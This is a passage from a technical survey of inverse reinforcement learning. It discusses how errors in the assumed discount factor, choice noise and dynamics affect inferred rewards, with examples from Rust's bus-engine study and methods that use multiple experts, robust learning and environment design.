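Economists call such an equality an exclusion restriction, and it serves the same purpose as a second environment. In the two-expert theorems, an action has the same reward in both environments but leads to different states. An exclusion restriction lets us make the same comparison between two states of one environment.

It also requires less, because only two entries of the reward have to be equal. But it works only if the researcher has already fixed the reference payoffs. Those payoffs determine the whole reward for any given discount factor, so the discount factor is the only remaining unknown, and the equality adds one equation for it.

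That equation can have several solutions because the difference in behaviour between the two states equals the discount factor times the difference in their prospects, and the value of those prospects also depends on the discount factor. A person who gives little weight to a large future difference can therefore behave exactly like someone who gives a lot of weight to a small one. Abbring and Daljord give an example with three states in which discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same choices. In the two states they compare, the action in question is worth 0.08 more than the reference action with a discount factor of 0.34, and 0.28 more with 0.95.

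They prove that, leaving aside values arbitrarily close to 1, only finitely many discount factors can fit if the two states differ in a suitable way. At most one can fit if the reference action erases the effects of earlier choices, as replacing an engine does. The data would determine Zurcher's discount factor if running costs were equal at two known mileages and the prospects there differed enough. They concede that this equality is questionable for buses.

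Another example shows how sensitive the inferred discount factor is to the assumption that two groups have exactly equal payoffs. Workers are novices, learners or seasoned. Working gains experience and shirking risks losing it. Relative to shirking, work has a payoff of −0.5 for novices and learners and 0.5 for seasoned workers. Novices work 44 percent of the time and learners 56 percent, because learners are closer to the better payoff and have experience to lose. If novices and learners are assumed to have equal payoffs, only a discount factor of 0.80 fits these choices. If learners actually found work less unpleasant by 0.1, the same choices would imply a discount factor of about 0.72.

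A known end date also helps, because nobody has a future to consider in the last period. Choices in that period reveal the payoffs directly. If payoffs are the same in the period before, choices in that earlier period then reveal the discount factor. The scrapped fleet would therefore clearly distinguish the two versions of Zurcher.

All these results assume that the researcher knows the distribution of the shocks. With that knowledge, a known formula for the payoffs can be enough to determine the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord cite work by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang showing that if the researcher assumes almost nothing about that distribution, every discount factor between 0 and 1 can fit the data, even with a known payoff formula.

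Second environments that leave the whole reward unchanged are hard to find in field data. In Rust's data, Zurcher also managed a group of older buses that accumulated mileage more slowly, but their engines cost less to replace ($7,513 instead of $9,499), and their inferred running-cost parameter was 2.29 instead of 4.83. With linear running costs, Rust's log-likelihoods imply a p-value of about 0.014 for the hypothesis that the two groups have the same payoffs. A learner that assumed a shared reward would attribute the whole difference in Zurcher's behaviour to how quickly the buses accumulated mileage.

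### Beliefs about where actions lead

People act on the consequences they expect. Magnac and Thesmar assume that these expectations match the true probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. They describe this assumption as quite strong. In their setting, it implies that people foresee shocks to the whole economy. They also point out that if the data recorded everything that determines a choice, nobody would ever observe the results of rejected options, so people could not learn the true probabilities from experience.

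Rust's study shows that the assumption is hard to satisfy even for a professional with over twenty years of experience. The model assumes that a bus's mileage next month does not depend on its mileage in previous months, but in the raw data it does. When a bus ran 1,000 miles more than its average in one month, it tended to run about 420 miles more than average in the next, other things being equal. The effect was not significant at the 1 percent level once Rust grouped mileage into bands, so he kept the simpler assumption.

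The company also moved older buses to charter work and quieter routes, which the model omits. Zurcher presumably knew about both patterns, so the model's dynamics probably differ from those he planned with.

The same choices cannot determine both the beliefs and the reward without further assumptions, because there are far too many unknowns. With 90 mileage bands and two actions, the choices provide 90 numbers, while the transition probabilities alone have about 16,000 entries.

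Researchers can infer beliefs if they know the reward. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis by Axel Anderson and colleagues that assumes a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. Where theaim of each serve is known, it then reveals how the server thinks direction affects the chance of winning. The study concludes that professionals serve suboptimally because their beliefs are distorted. However, it has to restrict the form those beliefs can take, and a server who also cared about saving energy or entertaining the crowd would appear to have false beliefs.

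In laboratory experiments by Mu and colleagues, also from 2025, subjects made suboptimal choices because their beliefs differed from those that Bayes' rule implies.

These studies reverse the usual method, which assumes correct beliefs and infers the reward. If tennis professionals misjudge their own serves, a learner that assumed correct beliefs would attribute the resulting choices to a preference for certain serves. The same problem affects newer algorithms that learn directly from recorded transitions without estimating the dynamics. Rawat and Rust note that these algorithms still assume rational expectations, because they treat what happened as what people expected.

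### How far off the other inputs may be

Abbring and Daljord cite a 2002 review by Frederick and colleagues, which found that estimates of human discount factors vary substantially between populations and between kinds of choice. A value from one setting is therefore a poor guide to another, even for a learner that needs only a rough figure. The review also found that the data are often inconsistent with exponential discounting and instead show present bias, an extra preference for immediate rewards.

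A common model of present bias gives an immediate reward a weight of 1 and a reward t steps away a weight of βδᵗ, with β below 1. If β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, a reward one step away has a weight of 0.665, but each further step reduces the weight by only 5 percent. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that a researcher needs at least two exclusion restrictions to determine both β and δ, since each restriction supplies one equation. The paper also notes that a variable that affects only the future usually supplies more than two such restrictions.

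Present bias causes a problem when a learner combines environments, because the same expert can appear to have a different discount factor in each. In the two-button example, suppose being in state B is worth 1, pressing the buttons costs nothing, and the expert has these present-biased weights. With reliable buttons, the expert's log-odds of pressing B are 0.665, the same as for an exponential discounter with a discount factor of 0.665. If the buttons work only one time in ten and otherwise leave the state unchanged, the log-odds are 0.459, which match a discount factor of 0.89. The expert appears more patient because the benefits of a press last longer when the buttons are unreliable.

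A learner that assumes 0.665 in both environments infers that being in B is worth 0.41 to the expert and that pressing button B is itself worth 0.39. This reward fits both sets of choices perfectly. If someone then swaps the wires of the reliable buttons, the learner predicts that the expert will press B 53 percent of the time, but the true figure is 34 percent. The expert is the same in both environments, and the learner's dynamics are correct.

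Differences in choice noise between people are harder to measure. Without outside information, such as the price of an engine, a researcher can't distinguish a person who chooses more carefully from one with larger rewards.

Even with that price, the estimates are imprecise. At a discount factor of 0.9999, Rust's figures imply a λ of $810 for Zurcher's newer buses and $746 for the older ones, a difference of about 9 percent. But the standard errors of the replacement costs behind these figures are 22 and 16 percent, so the difference could easily be chance. Ten years of records on one man's decisions are too little data to detect a difference of 3 percent, which was enough to cause a wrong choice in the two-button example.

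The estimate of the temperature λ also depends on the other assumptions. For the newer buses, assuming a discount factor of 0 raises it from $810 to $1,145, so a researcher cannot determine λ before choosing a discount factor.

Rewards are also harder to infer when a sample mixes different kinds of people. Magnac and Thesmar consider a population with two types that the data do not distinguish. Even with the discount factor and the shock distribution fixed, the choice probabilities of one type are almost arbitrary, because those of the other type can be adjusted to match the observed average. To address this, they assume that the types' payoffs differ by a constant amount and that this difference disappears after a certain date.

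### Testing an inferred reward without knowing the true one

Researchers can test an inferred reward by using it to predict behaviour in circumstances not used to estimate it. Rawat and Rust cite a 2006 study in which Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin estimated a model on the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted the treatment group's response. Lee and colleagues did the same for readers of serialised fiction in a 2026 study. These studies are the best field evidence that the usual assumptions can be close enough to be useful.

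Such a test covers only the change made in the experiment, and in the two-button example even a reward with the wrong sign could predict behaviour well after a small change. Large applications have the same limitation. Google researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. The inferred preferences are therefore useful for recommending routes, but a reward can improve recommendations without matching the drivers' actual reward.

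Some predictions do not require the true reward because they are the same under every reward that fits the data. Rawat and Rust cite work on such predictions by Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues. For instance, suppose the price of an engine rises by a known amount, and the researcher knows the scale of the shocks in dollars. Any two rewards that fit Zurcher's past choices differ by a shaping term. This term still cancels when the same increase is added to the replacement cost in both, so the two rewards predict the same response. This argument requires the correct discount factor and dynamics, and it fails if the change affects how fast buses accumulate mileage.

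Rawat and Rust conclude that predictions about new circumstances depend on assumptions that are hard to verify, and that there is still relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who do not optimise perfectly.

Games and paid experiments offer a more direct test, because the rules largely determine the reward. A researcher could infer a tennis player's reward from serves alone, under the usual assumption of correct beliefs, and compare it with the value of winning the game. Anderson and colleagues' findings suggest that the two would differ even for professionals, who have strong incentives and years of practice.

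## Methods that tolerate or reduce the error

When the assumed discount, rationality or dynamics may be wrong, a method can estimate the uncertain quantity, allow for a range of values, keep every reward that is still plausible, or look for environments in which the error does less harm. Researchers have tried all four approaches, but most of their methods deal with an error in one of the three quantities and treat the other two as exact.

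### Estimating the discount factors

The learner in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* must infer the experts' shared reward and each expert's discount factor. It is given the dynamics and, if the experts are noisy, their temperature.

Many more rewards fit when the discount factors are unknown. In the two-button example, being in state B adds a to the reward (truly 1), pressing button B subtracts c from it (truly 0), and each expert restricts a and c to a line whose slope is that expert's discount factor. If the discount factors are unknown, each additional expert adds one equation and one unknown, so both a and c stay free however many experts the learner observes. A pair (a, c) fits whenever the discount factor it implies for each expert, (γ + c)/a where γ is the expert's true discount factor, lies between 0 and 1.

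Larger environments usually leave less freedom, because each expert reveals many choice probabilities but still adds only one unknown discount factor. In a test problem with four states and three actions, two experts were not enough to identify the discount factors, because some reward fitted both experts perfectly at every pair of different discount factors on a grid with steps of 0.01. About 40 percent of these rewards lost, on average, more than half of the attainable total in 100 new environments with random dynamics and discount factors. With three experts, a reward fitted all of them only at the true discount factors, both in this problem and in two gridworlds.

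For noisy experts, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Propose a discount factor for each expert.
2. Look for one reward under which the predicted state visits match those of every expert.
3. If the visits match within a tolerance, score the proposal by the entropy of the policies. Otherwise, penalise it by the size of the mismatch.
4. Use the scores so far to choose the next proposal, and return the best one after a fixed number of rounds.

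The search took about 50 proposals for three experts, where a full grid would have had a million.

In the four-state problem, the true discount factors were 0.30, 0.50 and 0.95, and the algorithm returned 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98. Only the true values fit exactly, but the algorithm accepts approximate fits, and the values it returned fit closely enough. The reward it inferred lost 21 percent of the attainable total in new environments. In the two gridworlds, the losses were 4 percent and zero. The algorithm always ranked the experts correctly from least to most patient.

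A second version handles experts who always choose optimally. A simple extension of the standard method gave two experts with different policies the same discount factor. The improved version first finds the choices at which some reward makes the expert's action strictly better than an alternative. It then picks the reward that maximizes the smallest of these advantages. The rewards it inferred lost at most 4 percent in new environments.

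The usual maximum-likelihood objective in this setting weights the log-probability of the choice at step t by γᵗ. Log-probabilities are negative, so lowering γ moves the later terms closer to zero and can raise the objective even when the fit gets worse. The optimum may therefore fail to reproduce the experts' policies. Weighting every observed choice equally would remove this bias.

Unknown temperatures are easier to handle algebraically than unknown discount factors. In the two-expert equations, each temperature multiplies the logarithm of an observed policy, so the equations stay linear when the temperatures are unknown. A learner could solve for the value functions and the ratio of the temperatures together, provided that the surplus equations constrain that ratio, as they did for the experts with a habit of pressing the button of their current state. Unknown discount factors make the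 equations nonlinear because they multiply the unknown value functions, so the learner has to search for them. Economists can sometimes narrow that search with exclusion restrictions.

### What joint estimation cannot settle

These methods don't fix the values of a few parameters, but they still assume how the experts plan. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) consider a learner without that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. For any reward and any policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy, so behaviour alone gives no information about the reward.

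Preferring simple pairs of planner and reward does not help, because some degenerate pairs are always almost as simple as the simplest explanation. One pairs a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward read off the policy. Another pairs a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward with the negative of that reward. A third pairs a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward with a reward of zero everywhere.

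The entropy-regularised model also allows a negated combination. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the temperature λ leaves every choice probability unchanged in every environment, so observing more environments can't rule this combination out. Learners avoid it by assuming that λ is positive, which is sensible for most experts but doesn't follow from the data.

### Allowing for a range of dynamics

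*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that must act under different dynamics from the expert's. The learner knows its own dynamics and how often the expert visited each state. The reward depends only on the state, because the best action for reaching a goal can differ between the two sets of dynamics.

The standard method looks for a reward that makes the learner visit each state as often as the expert did. Compared with a learner whose expert faced the same dynamics, it loses at most

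γR / (1 − γ)² × D,

where R is the largest absolute reward. D is the largest difference between the two sets of next-state probabilities for any state and action, added up over next states. Suppose R is 1 and the probabilities of two outcomes are each wrong by 0.01, so that D is 0.02. At a discount factor of 0.90, the bound allows a loss of 1.8, when totals can run from −10 to 10. At 0.99 it allows a loss of 198 out of a possible 200, which is hardly a guarantee.

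This bound is compatible with the worst-case theorems, in which a tiny error in the dynamics could reverse the ranking of policies. Here the learner acts under the same dynamics that it used to match the expert's visits, so its behaviour produces those visits whichever reward it infers, and an odd reward does no harm. The bound does not apply when the reward is used in a third environment.

Viano and colleagues give an example of how the loss arises. The expert can take an action that usually leads to a good state but sometimes fails and leads to a bad one. This action never fails in the learner's environment, so to match the expert's visits, the learner deliberately goes to the bad state as often as the expert ended up there by accident. The loss is proportional to D, although at a discount factor of 0.90 it is only a tenth of the bound.

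Their robust algorithm trains the learner against an opponent who takes control with some probability at every step and makes the worst possible move. It repeats these steps:

1. Compute how often the learner and opponent together visit each state.
2. Raise the reward of states that the expert visited more often, and lower the reward of states that it visited less often.
3. Recompute the learner's best noisy policy and the opponent's most harmful one for the new reward.

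The algorithm returns the learner's policy without the opponent. In the example, if the opponent takes control as often as the expert's action fails, the opponent accounts for all the failures. The learner then always heads for the good state and loses nothing.

The robust algorithm generally has a weaker guarantee than the standard method, because its guarantee includes an extra term of 2R/(1 − γ)² times the opponent's probability of taking control. At a discount factor of 0.90 and a probability of 0.1, this term is 20R, which is the whole possible range. The support for the algorithm is therefore mainly experimental.

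Viano and colleagues tested their robust method on five grid tasks in which 0 to 20 percent of the expert's moves and 0 to 10 percent of the learner's moves were random. As the expert's environment became noisier, the standard method got worse, while the robust one stayed close to a policy computed from the true reward. With little noise in the expert's environment, the robust method was sometimes slightly worse than the standard one because it was too cautious. It also did better than a standard method in a grid with continuous states and actions.

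The main comparisons on the five grid tasks use the opponent strength that performed best. A user could not choose it this way, because measuring performance requires the true reward. Viano and colleagues suggest setting the opponent's probability to half a rough estimate of D. Setting it too low brought back the standard method's steady decline, while setting it too high reduced performance only slightly, so it seems safer to guess high.

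A version for several experts would need a separate range for each environment, because the learner relies on differences between the environments and can't treat them all as disturbed copies of its own. It would also need a different kind of adversary, because the one in this algorithm tries to lower the learner's total reward, while with several experts the most harmful dynamics are those that lead the learner to infer the wrong reward.

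The unreliable buttons show what such a version might do. Suppose both experts have a discount factor of 0.90, the second expert's buttons fail 5 percent of the time, and the learner knows only that the failure rate is between 2.5 and 10 percent. The two policies are then consistent with values of a from 0.5 to 2, with c = 0.9(a − 1). If someone swaps the wires of reliable buttons, pressing A is at least as good as pressing B for every reward in this range, so the learner can safely press A. If the failure rate could be above 10 percent, pressing B would be better for some of the rewards, and neither button would be safe.

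### Keeping a set of rewards

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the model of the expert's mistakes with a declared limit, ε, on how much reward those mistakes lose. For each expert, the learner finds every reward function under which the expert's total reward is within ε of the best possible. It then keeps only the reward functions that meet this condition for all the experts.

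The learner first estimates how often each expert takes each action in each state. It then uses linear programming to find the rewards that fit these estimates, given the dynamics and discount factor of the experts' shared environment. Each reward's entries must be non-negative and add up to 1, which fixes its scale. Because a constant reward always fits, the method then picks the reward that most favours the experts over a baseline policy known to be poor.

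Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about how far truly optimal behaviour can fall short under any remaining reward. The shortfall is small if some mixture of the experts behaves almost optimally and their declared limits are small. It can also be small when no expert is close to optimal, provided that each badly wrong reward is ruled out by at least one expert's declared limit.

They tested the second case on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each expert knew how to use only one portal and ignored the rest. Under the reward inferred from one expert, optimal behaviour fell short by 0.389. With 20 experts, the shortfall was 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, it only dropped from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method treated the experts' common mistakes as preferences. In another test, a language model learned to judge sequences of arithmetic tool calls from five sources that could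 each use only one tool. It rated the correct sequence above a nearly correct one 75 percent of the time.

#### When the declared limits are wrong

The guarantees assume that the declared limits exclude none of the rewards the learner is meant to recover. Limits that are too strict can exclude the true reward, but loosening them too far leaves too many possible rewards. The two-button example shows both effects and what a second environment adds.

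Suppose the learner knows that being in B is worth 1, so only the penalty c for pressing B is unknown. An expert with a discount factor of 0.90 presses A by mistake 29 percent of the time and loses 0.26 per step on average as a result. If the declared limit on this loss is exactly 0.26, the learner keeps every c from 0 to 1.27, which includes the true value. If the limit is 0.20, it keeps only values from 0.21 to 1.18, which excludes the true value. The learner has overrated the expert's skill, so it attributes the mistakes to a penalty for pressing B, and nothing in the data contradicts this.

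Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits when the true ones are unknown, then tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data and whether the rewards still satisfy the limits. With this single expert, checking only that some reward remains would not be enough, because the set of remaining rewards never becomes empty. As the limit approaches zero, the set shrinks toward c = 0.9, under which the buttons are equally good.

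Suppose a second expert has the same discount factor and makes mistakes just as often, but its wires are swapped, so button A leads to B. With exact limits, the first expert rules out negative values of c and the second rules out positive ones, leaving only the true value of 0. Limits of 0.30 leave values of c between −0.14 and 0.14. No reward satisfies limits of 0.20, so the learner can tell that something is wrong.

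Errors lead to a contradiction only if they do not offset one another. With limits of 0.20 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second, the learner keeps the values from 0.21 to 0.48 and excludes the true value without producing a contradiction.

Declared limits on how far an expert falls short of optimal can also allow for errors in the learner's other assumptions. If the learner uses the wrong discount factor, an expert who chose perfectly will seem to fall short, but the true reward stays in the set as long as the limit covers the apparent shortfall. The same holds for errors in the assumed temperature or dynamics. Someone still has to estimate how large the limit should be.

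#### Choosing from the set

Most algorithms pick one of the rewards that remain consistent with the data, more or less arbitrarily, and then treat it as true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead choose the decision whose worst loss over all these rewards is smallest. This worst loss also shows whether the data are good enough for the decision.

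They turned the idea into an algorithm for one task, which is to estimate how much better one policy is than another under the true reward. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate from recorded behaviour how often each policy and each expert visits every state and action.
2. Explore the experts' environments to estimate their dynamics.
3. Find the remaining reward that most favours the first policy, and the one that most favours the second.
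4. Return the midpoint of the two differences as the estimate, and half the distance between them as the largest possible error.

Unlike the method of Kim and colleagues, this algorithm accepts experts from environments with different dynamics. It also accepts comparisons between policies or between recorded sequences of actions. Tasks have a fixed number of steps and no discounting, so there is no discount factor to get wrong.

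In an example with three kinds of objects on a road, the true difference between two policies was 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the rewards still consistent with that feedback gave differences from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm returned 0.20 with a largest possible error of 0.82. A method that picked one of these rewards arbitrarily could have been wrong by up to 1.64. The test used exact policies and dynamics, so it does not measure how well the estimates in steps 1 and 2 work.

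Lazzati and Metelli prove that the amount of data needed grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Their proof assumes that at least one reward satisfies all the limits with some margin, and the amount of data grows as the inverse square of that margin. In the example with exact limits and swapped wires, only the true reward remains, so there is no margin and the theorem does not apply. Looser limits restore the guarantee but enlarge the set of remaining rewards.

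The declared limits matter just as much here, because if they exclude the true reward, the algorithm calculates the largest error over a set of wrong rewards and the reported value is meaningless.

### Choosing better environments

A learner can also keep its assumptions and observe experts in environments that magnify errors less. In the two-button example, the lines for the experts with discount factors of 0.90 and 0.95 crossed at only 1.5 degrees. If both experts have a discount factor of 0.90 but the second has swapped wires, the lines cross at 84 degrees. The table shows what a learner infers after making the same mistake with each pair of experts. The true values are a = 1 and c = 0.

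| Mistake | Second expert with discount factor 0.95 | Second expert with swapped wires |
|---|---|---|
| First expert's discount factor taken as 0.92 | a = 1.67, c = 0.63 | a = 0.99, c = 0.01 |
| Second expert's temperature of 1.1 taken as 1 | a = −0.73, c = −1.55 | a = 0.95, c = −0.04 |
| Second expert's buttons fail 5 percent of the time, taken as never | a = −0.90, c = −1.71 | a = 0.95, c = −0.05 |

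Swapping the wires makes all three errors small, even though the learner can't identify which mistake it has made. Most environments will not provide such a clear contrast, so several groups have looked for ways to find the most useful environments.

#### Looking for the environment where the estimate would do worst

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose where the expert acts next, based on what it has inferred so far. In each round, the learner does the following:

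1. Draw a sample of rewards that are plausible given the behaviour observed so far.
2. For every available environment, find the policy that does best on average over this sample, and compute how far it falls short of the best policy for each reward.
3. Ask the expert to act in the environment with the largest average shortfall.
4. Update the plausible rewards.

If the largest shortfall reaches zero, the average of the plausible rewards leads to an optimal policy in every available environment.

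In a maze with three goals and patches of lava, the learner could move obstacles between rounds. After three rounds, it had found all the goals and most of the lava. With one fixed maze, it found only the nearest goal, because the expert never went to the others. Random mazes didn't reveal all the goals either.

A version for larger problems, which treats separate reward estimates as the plausible rewards, was tested on a continuous maze and three simulated robots. The learner saw 50 demonstrations, and Kleine Buening and colleagues then used the inferred reward to train a new policy in environments where the learner had never seen the expert. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert's level, the results were:

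| Test environments | One fixed environment | Random choice | Designed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 52 | 53 | 71 |
| Hopper | 34 | 56 | 52 |
| HalfCheetah | 16 | 40 | 35 |
| Swimmer | 44 | 53 | 69 |

The average score over the four tasks rose from about 37 with one environment to 51 with several randomly chosen ones, and to 57 with several deliberately chosen ones. So most of the improvement came from using different environments, not from how they were chosen. In Swimmer, copying the expert's actions scored 130, higher than using any inferred reward, so a reward isn't always the best thing to transfer.

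#### Looking for the most informative dynamics

Villin and colleagues' learner first takes the available dynamics in turn, then picks the most informative ones. After the first phase, the number of available dynamics does not affect how fast the guaranteed loss falls.

Their random problems separate the benefit of diversity from the benefit of active choice. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics after 100 demonstrations. In the "evenly different" sets, any two dynamics differed substantially, while the "unevenly different" sets mixed similar dynamics with a few unusual ones.

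| Choice of dynamics | Evenly different sets | Unevenly different sets |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Each in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Method of Kleine Buening and colleagues | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Active choice from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |

Actively choosing the dynamics helps most when many of them are near-duplicates. Taking them in turn then wastes most of the demonstrations, and active choice cuts the loss by about a third. When all the dynamics differ, taking them in turn is almost as good as active choice. Active choice from the start also did slightly better than the two-phase method that the theory covers.

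The two groups disagree about environments in which the expert cannot reach any goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider these environments uninformative and see their method's tendency to avoid them as an advantage, whereas the learner in the later work often chose them. The disagreement stems partly from the model of the expert, since random wandering is informative under entropy regularisation. A learner that assumes the wrong temperature might misjudge how informative the wandering is.

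#### Teaching instead of observing

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider a teacher who knows the reward and wants to convey it with as little feedback as possible. The teacher first picks environments one by one, each time choosing the one that rules out the most remaining wrong rewards. It then selects low-effort feedback within these environments that rules those rewards out. Under the same budget, this led to substantially lower losses in new environments than spreading the feedback evenly.

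The teacher can give demonstrations, compare two sequences of actions, correct a sequence, or stop one partway. Demonstrations narrowed down the reward most when there were only five pieces of feedback, because each one shows that an action was better than all its alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it down most, because the teacher can compare any two sequences, including ones that no sensible expert would produce.

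Comparisons also have an advantage when the dynamics are uncertain, because the two sequences being compared are fixed and the learner can add up their rewards without knowing any transition probabilities. For the same reason, the algorithm of Lazzati and Metelli needs no exploration to use comparisons. The learner still needs the discount factor, unless the task has none. The advantage disappears if people judge a sequence by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour, as Knox and colleagues suggested, because that shortfall depends on the dynamics.

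Larian and colleagues interpret feedback as if people always preferred the better option. The learner then does not need a temperature parameter, but a single mistaken answer can rule out the true reward.

#### Transfer from one environment to a known target

Sometimes the learner has only one expert environment but knows the target environment where it will use the reward. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Guang-Yuan Hao and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a "coupled minimax" approach for this case. According to Villin and colleagues, the approach guarantees a certain accuracy from a finite amount of data if the expert's data cover the situations that arise in the target environment.

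Good coverage reduces sampling error, but data from one source can't rule out potential shaping. A guarantee based on one source therefore also needs an assumption, such as the known reference payoffs used in economics. More data of the same kind will not correct errors in that assumption or in the source's assumed discount factor or dynamics.

#### Selecting environments with imperfect models

The methods for choosing environments still assume that the learner's model of each environment is right. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method for large problems does not need explicit transition probabilities, but it needs simulators that behave like the environments where the expert acts. Villin and colleagues gave their learner the exact dynamics.

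If the learner has only estimates of the dynamics, selecting an environment may introduce another error. A learner that looks for the most unusual of 100 environments will tend to pick one whose difference from the others it has overestimated. In the example with unreliable buttons, this overestimate made the learner underestimate how much the experts cared about where they ended up. Measuring the selected environment's dynamics again with new data would reduce this problem.

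### Which errors each strategy addresses

The table compares how the methods treat each of the three quantities.

| Method | Discount factor | Temperature | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* | estimates one for each expert | assumes it is known, or that experts are optimal | assumes they are known |
| Viano and colleagues | assumes it is known | fixes it | allows for a range |
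| Kim and colleagues | assumes it is known; limits can absorb an error | replaces it with a declared limit | assumes one known or sampled environment; limits can absorb an error |
| Lazzati and Metelli | has none | replaces it with a declared limit | estimates them for each environment |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | assumes it is known | can estimate it in the version for small problems | needs exact dynamics or simulators |
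| Villin and colleagues | has none | assumes it is known; a small error adds a limited loss | assumes they are known |
| Larian and colleagues | assumes it is known | assumes error-free feedback | assumes they are known, but comparisons do not need them |

The discount factor gets the least attention. Only one of these methods estimates it, and two experts were not enough to determine it even in a four-state problem. Two methods do without a discount factor by giving tasks a fixed number of steps. This helps only if the expert also plans that way, which is not true of a person who discounts hyperbolically or looks further ahead than the task lasts.

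Declared limits cover the widest range of errors because they restrict how much reward an expert loses without specifying the cause. However, a generous limit discards small differences in behaviour, which are all that distinguish two experts with discount factors of 0.90 and 0.95. If the learner knows that being in B is worth 1 and declares the exact limits for both experts, the first expert rules out values of c above 1.27 and the second rules out those above 1.32, so the second excludes nothing that the first allows. Limits therefore work best when the environments differ as much as the swapped buttons do, because even wide sets of possible rewards then overlap very little.
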